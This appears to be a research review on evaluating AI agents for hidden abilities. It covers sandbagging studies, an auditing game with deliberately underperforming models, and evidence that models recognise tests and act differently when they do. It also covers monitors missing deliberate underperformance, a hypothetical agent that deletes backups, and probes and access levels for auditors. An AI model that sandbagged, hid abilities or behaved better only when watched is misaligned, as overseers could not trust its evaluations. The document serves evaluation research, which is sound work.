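Say the evaluator starts out thinking that the agent is as likely to have the ability as to lack it. He also believes that if it has the ability, his prompts and tools have an 80% chance of bringing it out. If the agent then fails, the probability that it has the ability is still

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

With elicitation that works 99% of the time, this falls to about 1%. But suppose that one in ten agents with this ability would hide it however the evaluator asked. Even if his elicitation never failed on the other nine, the probability would be

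0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%,

and no amount of further prompting would reduce it.

Stronger elicitation can raise a model's score substantially. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 gained about 20 points from a different scaffold.

Further training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, summarises two studies of models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide an ability. In one, by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on a few good examples often restored the ability. In the other, by Hofstätter and colleagues, prompts restored it on multiple-choice questions, but for one type of model only further training restored it on a coding task. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that this type of model couldn't write the code.

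In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used even less training to restore the full performance of their sandbagging models, which performed below their true ability. They trained the models on a single correct example of the task.

In all these studies, the researchers had hidden the ability themselves, so they knew what to look for and when they had found all of it. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar agent doesn't know either of these things.

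### What the evaluator can tell apart

In an October 2026 preprint, Mahran considers the evaluator's limits as well as the agent's, and describes each by the inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that an agent can't tell apart form a group, and these groups make up the agent's partition of all possible inputs. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it distinguishes every pair of inputs that the other does. Often neither of two agents is as sharp as the other, because each distinguishes some pair that the other can't.

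The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply depends on the input only through what the agent perceives. The agent must therefore give the same reply to any two inputs it can't tell apart.

In Mahran's example, each input is a worked solution to a problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are twenty possible inputs. The evaluator is a judge who reads only the final answer, so his partition has ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution with the same answer.

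Suppose an examinee misreads every 8 as a 3. It has to give the same reply to a solution ending in 8 as to one ending in 3. The judge can tell the two solutions apart, so if no reply is acceptable for both, he will catch the examinee on one of them. Another examinee reads the reasoning as well as the answer. It can pass every test this judge can grade, provided each input has an acceptable reply. It can also ignore the reasoning and reply exactly as if it had read only the answer.

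Mahran's bound is one-sided because an agent can always act as if it saw less than it does, but can't act on a difference it doesn't see. Tests can therefore show that an agent is less sharp than the evaluator, but can't put an upper limit on how sharp the agent is.

### The echo test

The echo test captures everything the judge can learn in this way. The judge sends an input and accepts any reply that looks the same to him as the input. For example, if he compares only final answers and sends a flawed solution ending in 7, he accepts any solution ending in 7.

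An examinee can pass on every input if and only if it is at least as sharp as the evaluator. But an examinee that sharp could also pass any other test that he can grade, so no other such test would tell him more about what the examinee can distinguish. With the judge in the example, four examinees who all try to pass would get these results:

| What the examinee reads | Groups in its partition | Result |
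|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 20 | Passes |
| Answer only | 10 | Passes |
| Answer only, with 8 misread as 3 | 9 | Fails |
| Reasoning and answer, with 8 misread as 3 | 18 | Fails |

The judge can't tell whether an examinee that passes also reads the reasoning. Giving the examinee more time or better prompts wouldn't help the judge, because its replies would look the same. Adding a second copy of the judge wouldn't help either, but adding a judge who reads only the reasoning would. Together, these two different judges can distinguish all twenty inputs, so a willing examinee can prove to them that it reads the reasoning.

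The second judge still can't prove that an examinee doesn't read the reasoning. An examinee that replies to every solution with a valid one fails whenever the original was flawed, whether it missed the flaw or chose to ignore it.

Mahran also warns against treating failure as a sign of concealment. An evaluator who did that with the echo test would suspect the two examinees that misread 8 as 3, but never the one in the first row, even if it was concealing that it could read the reasoning. Mahran therefore recommends that any test of a method for detecting concealment include models that really lack the ability, to measure how often the method wrongly flags them.

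### Exact imitation

An agent at least as sharp as some weaker agent could in principle give the weaker agent's reply to every input. The two agents would then be behaviourally equivalent, and no evaluator who only observes behaviour could tell them apart, however sharp the evaluator. Mahran concludes that a safety case that relies only on behaviour to show that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated.

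An agent that imitated a weaker one on every possible input would never use its extra ability, so it would be no more dangerous than the weaker agent. The worrying case is an agent that imitates the weaker one only in tests. Mahran's results also hold for any limited set of inputs, including the set an evaluator tests. The two agents then differ only on inputs outside that set. This is the problem of triggers that are rarer in testing than in use.

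An evaluator can detect an imperfect imitation only on an input where the two agents' replies look different to him. Even then, he has shown only that the agent isn't identical to the weaker one. Any behaviour could come from some honest agent, so to infer concealment he also needs to know what honest weak agents are like, such as which mistakes they usually make.

Mahran predicts that giving an agent more time or better tools won't make its concealment easier to detect, unless the extra help breaks the imitation. But a more discerning evaluator may detect concealment that fooled the previous one. Nobody has tested these predictions.

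### How real agents differ from the theory

The theory assumes that an agent carries nothing over from one input to the next, but the disk agent keeps information in its notes file. An evaluator can restore the same notes before each test, but the conclusions then apply only to an agent with those notes.

The theory also assumes that the same input always gets the same reply. Mahran handles random choices by treating the seed as part of the input. If the evaluator can't control the seed, an agent that can't distinguish two inputs may still pass on both by luck, with a chance of at most one in four. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the chance of passing all ten tests is at most 4⁻⁵, or about one in a thousand.

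The theory sets no limit on what an agent can compute. Mahran proves that a rule for imitating a weaker agent exists, but a real agent would have to work out that rule and know how the weaker agent's replies look to the evaluator. The theory therefore makes concealment look easier than it is. Mahran cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), who told models to underperform while another model monitored their reasoning and answers. The monitor caught most of the attempts that lowered the score as intended, missing 2–6% when the models didn't know about it and 16–36% when they did.

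The biggest difficulty for evaluators of language models is that a model can distinguish two inputs without knowing what to do with them. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other, so it passes the echo test even if it can't do anything useful. When such a model fails to switch off the monitoring software, it is usually not because it confused two prompts. The part of the theory that lets an evaluator detect weakness therefore barely applies to language models, as Mahran more or less acknowledges, though the part about imitation still applies.

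A perfect score on the echo test proves something only if the evaluator tries every input of interest. The evaluator can easily do this for twenty solutions, but not for every server the disk agent might encounter.

### When a model recognises a test

An agent can behave differently in tests only if something about the tests reveals what they are. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) collects evidence that recent models often notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote the paper with AVERI. The paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that have speculated in their written reasoning about being in a test.

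In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that recognition of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A model's written reasoning can also understate how often it recognizes tests. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken recognition at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put its recognition into words at a rate of only 0.8%. A newer method, which describes activations in words, found signs of unspoken recognition 16% of the time. These figures come from different models, tests and methods, so they don't form a trend.

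Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. If it does, the effect on the score depends on how often the model recognises tests. Let r be the share of tests that it recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, and b its rate in the others. The evaluator will measure

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose the disk agent deletes backups in 10% of the runs it believes are tests and 30% of the rest. If it recognises 20% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 26%, close to the 30% expected in use. If it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate will be 12%. The agent may also mistake some real sessions for tests, which would lower the rate in use a little. The same calculation works for ability tests, with success rates in place of misbehaviour rates.

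Comparing the runs in which the agent mentioned being tested with those in which it didn't could give misleading values for a and b, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the most artificial tests may also offer the strongest temptation to misbehave. Apollo Research and OpenAI avoided this problem by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed statements about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such statements, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

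This is good evidence that recognition affected o3's behaviour, although a model may behave oddly when it continues from reasoning that somebody else has edited. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead weakened the internal representations linked to recognising tests, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume models always recognise black-box tests and that this always affects the results. This assumption may be a sensible precaution, but the evidence doesn't show that it's true. Measured recognition rates are mostly well below 50%, and the editing experiment covered only one model.

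### How much access do evaluators need?

Neither of these experiments was possible with ordinary black-box access. The choice is not simply between black-box access and full access, however. Casper and colleagues list what each kind of access makes possible:

| Access | What the evaluator can add |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches for bad inputs |
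| Probabilities of outputs | Searches guided by how close the model came to a bad output |
| Gradients | Searches guided by how each small change in the input would affect the output |
| Weights and activations | Study of the model's internal representations, and attacks that change them directly |
| Further training | Attempts to recover suppressed abilities |
| Development records | Checks of the training data, the methods and the developer's own test results |

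Casper and colleagues mainly argue that better access makes failures easier to find. When a weak search finds no input that makes the model misbehave, that is only weak evidence that no such input exists. An evaluator with internal access can use gradients to direct the search, or attack the model's internal representations without having to find a suitable input at all. A model that withstands such attacks is more reassuring than one that has only passed a list of tests. They also point out that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to other, open models.

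They concede that black-box attacks on language models, particularly handwritten ones, can be about as good as attacks that use internal access. But the methods find different failures. Gradient-based searches tend to produce gibberish that no human tester would think of.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum, because only tests of the finished model show how it behaves. They add that such tests expose few trade secrets, can take place before release, and don't require a new method each time the developer changes the architecture.

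But they also say that black-box access isn't always enough, because it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they worked responsibly. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 began giving emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula might have questioned it before it did harm.

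Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much further access it needs. The auditor states what he will presume about the system and which error rates he can accept, then works out what evidence he needs. The presumption matters a great deal when testing whether an ability is absent. If he presumes that the agent can't switch off monitoring software, one success by the agent proves otherwise. If he presumes that it can, failed attempts won't be enough to show that it can't, and he may have to train the model further or examine its activations.

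Casper and colleagues therefore disagree with Cen and Alur less than their titles and conclusions suggest, since a minimum level of access can be necessary without being sufficient. They differ mainly in emphasis. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors often need access to the whole development process, and warn that access that is too broad could harm a company or help attackers.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to read a model's unedited reasoning, inspect its activations, train it further, and test versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress the model's recognition of tests, Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it thinks they should get the same access as the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo Research would itself receive this access, so it isn't neutral,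 but that doesn't weaken its argument about recognised tests.

The usual objection to giving outside auditors internal access is that they might leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own analyses through a remote interface, without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. They mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Designing the interface is still an open problem, because an auditor could reconstruct a model from some kinds of internal information.

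### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how much it helps in practice to have deeper access to a model. A red team prepared five language models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they performed below their ability on some tasks unless a hidden condition was met. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

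The tasks included reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses. Cedar held back on many of them, while Oak held back only on the hacking exercises. The blue team could compare each model with a small model that it knew to be honest, but not with the other models.

In the first phase, the team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes on the models' activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It gave these probabilities that each model was sandbagging on at least one task:

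| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team caught one of the two sandbaggers both with and without training access. It wrongly accused all three harmless models without that access and two of them with it. In its first report, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it most suspected Oak of underperforming on reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't holding back.

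One correct verdict out of five is a little worse than chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. The results show that a serious effort can fail badly, but this game and an easier trial covered only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to provide reliable error rates.

The false alarms matter as much as the missed sandbagger. In the first phase, the blue team was more suspicious of Yew than of any other model, but Yew was an honest small model that the red team had padded to look like a larger one. Mahran recommends including honestly weak models of this kind. The noughts-and-crosses task could also cause false alarms, because the small comparison model won or drew 97% of its games against a perfect opponent and did better than some much larger models. A harmless large model could therefore look as if it were playing badly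 on purpose.

The team had probes in the first phase, so it was not purely black-box. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, and relying on them would have led to somewhat better verdicts. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to use them much.

Training on one correct example brought back the full performance of both sandbaggers. The blue team used this method to catch Cedar but ran out of time before trying it on Oak's hacking or on Yew. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have caught Oak and reduced the suspicion of Yew. But training also raised some harmless models' scores, such as Baobab's on the science questions. A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model was hiding an ability, because the training may have taught it something new or shown it what kind of answer the test required.

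The example also had to come from the task being tested. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse requests, didn't work. An evaluator therefore needs at least one correct solution to the task, and may not have one when testing for an ability that nobody has demonstrated yet.

In this game, the red team trained the models directly to underperform. A model that learned to underperform on its own might be easier to catch, because it might reason about its plan in writing, or harder to catch, because it might resist further training.

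Adding random noise to a model's weights is another method that needs internal access. Mahran describes experiments by Tice and colleagues (2025) in which honest models got steadily worse as the noise increased, while models that were underperforming on purpose often improved. One likely explanation is that the noise disrupted the underperformance before it did much damage to the ability. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark for models instructed to underperform. Tice and colleagues expect a weaker effect on harder tasks, since noise may destroy fragile abilities before it disrupts the underperformance.

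### Estimating risk with a probe

Srivastava, whose bounds on rare triggers assume that the evaluator sees only outputs, also considers an evaluator with a probe. The probe examines the model's internals during a run and reports whether some condition is present, such as the disk agent's hasty mode. Its specificity, α₀, is the chance that it reports careful mode when the agent is careful. Its sensitivity, α₁, is the chance that it reports hasty mode when the agent is hasty. Srivastava defines the probe's quality as

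γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses.

If the agent is hasty in a share p of real sessions, the probe will report hasty mode in a share q = pγ + (1 − α₀). An evaluator who knows the probe's accuracy can turn this around:

p = (q − (1 − α₀)) / γ.

Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 0.9 and the probe classifies 42% of sessions as hasty. Then p = (0.42 − 0.1)/0.8 = 40%. With 1,000 sessions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only for deleted backups would miss the 70% of hasty sessions in which the agent leaves the backup alone.

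Srivastava goes on to estimate the overall deployment risk. His theorem states that, to get within ε of the true risk with a failure probability of at most η, it is enough to have

m ≥ 18/(γ²ε²) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and the same number from testing. With γ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.05, that is about 61,700 of each.

The published proof doesn't establish this result. The theorem needs the average loss when the condition is present and when it is absent, and Srivastava's formula for correcting these averages for the probe's mistakes is wrong in general. For example, suppose the condition is present in 10% of cases and always causes a loss of 1, there is no loss otherwise, and the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the condition is present. The formula gives an average loss of 0.56 when the condition is present, instead of 1. More basically, if hasty notes never occur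 in testing, no number of test runs can show how much damage the agent does in hasty mode.

Besides, an evaluator who can sample real sessions and judge how they turned out doesn't need a probe to estimate the average loss. He can simply average the losses. The standard inequality that Srivastava uses in his proof, applied directly to the losses, gives

ln(2/η)/(2ε²) ≈ 740

sessions for the same precision. A probe is more useful when the damage is hard to judge or appears only months later, or when the evaluator wants to know how often the agent is in a certain mode.

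### Limits of a probe as evidence

The estimate of p is only as good as the evaluator's knowledge of the probe. Suppose that the agent is really hasty in one session out of a thousand, and that the probe's specificity is 85%, not 90% as the evaluator believes. The probe will report hasty mode in about 15% of sessions, and the formula will give

(0.15 − 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 6%,

or about 60 times the true figure. More sessions won't correct this.

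A probe's accuracy can also change from one task to another, as it did with the double negatives. Evaluators can measure a probe's sensitivity only on runs where they know the condition is present, and they have no such runs when they are looking for a trigger that nobody has found.

A developer could also make a probe unreliable by training against it. Taylor and colleagues forbade this in their game because earlier research showed that training can hide what such detectors look for. Apollo Research argues that activations are harder to disguise than outputs. That is plausible, but an evaluator would still want to know whether the developer used the same probe in training.

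Behavioural tests are poor at showing that something is absent, and Casper and colleagues hope that internal access will provide better evidence. They give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to flatter a user's political views. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against flattery than any collection of sample answers.

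But Mahran's argument about evaluators also applies to probes. If a probe gives the same result for two different internal states, that doesn't show that the model treats them as the same. A probe that finds nothing is therefore another failed test, and the cause may be a flaw in the probe. The evaluator can check for this by giving the disk agent notes that he knows will make it hasty and counting how often the probe detects the change. He can do this only for conditions he already knows how to produce.
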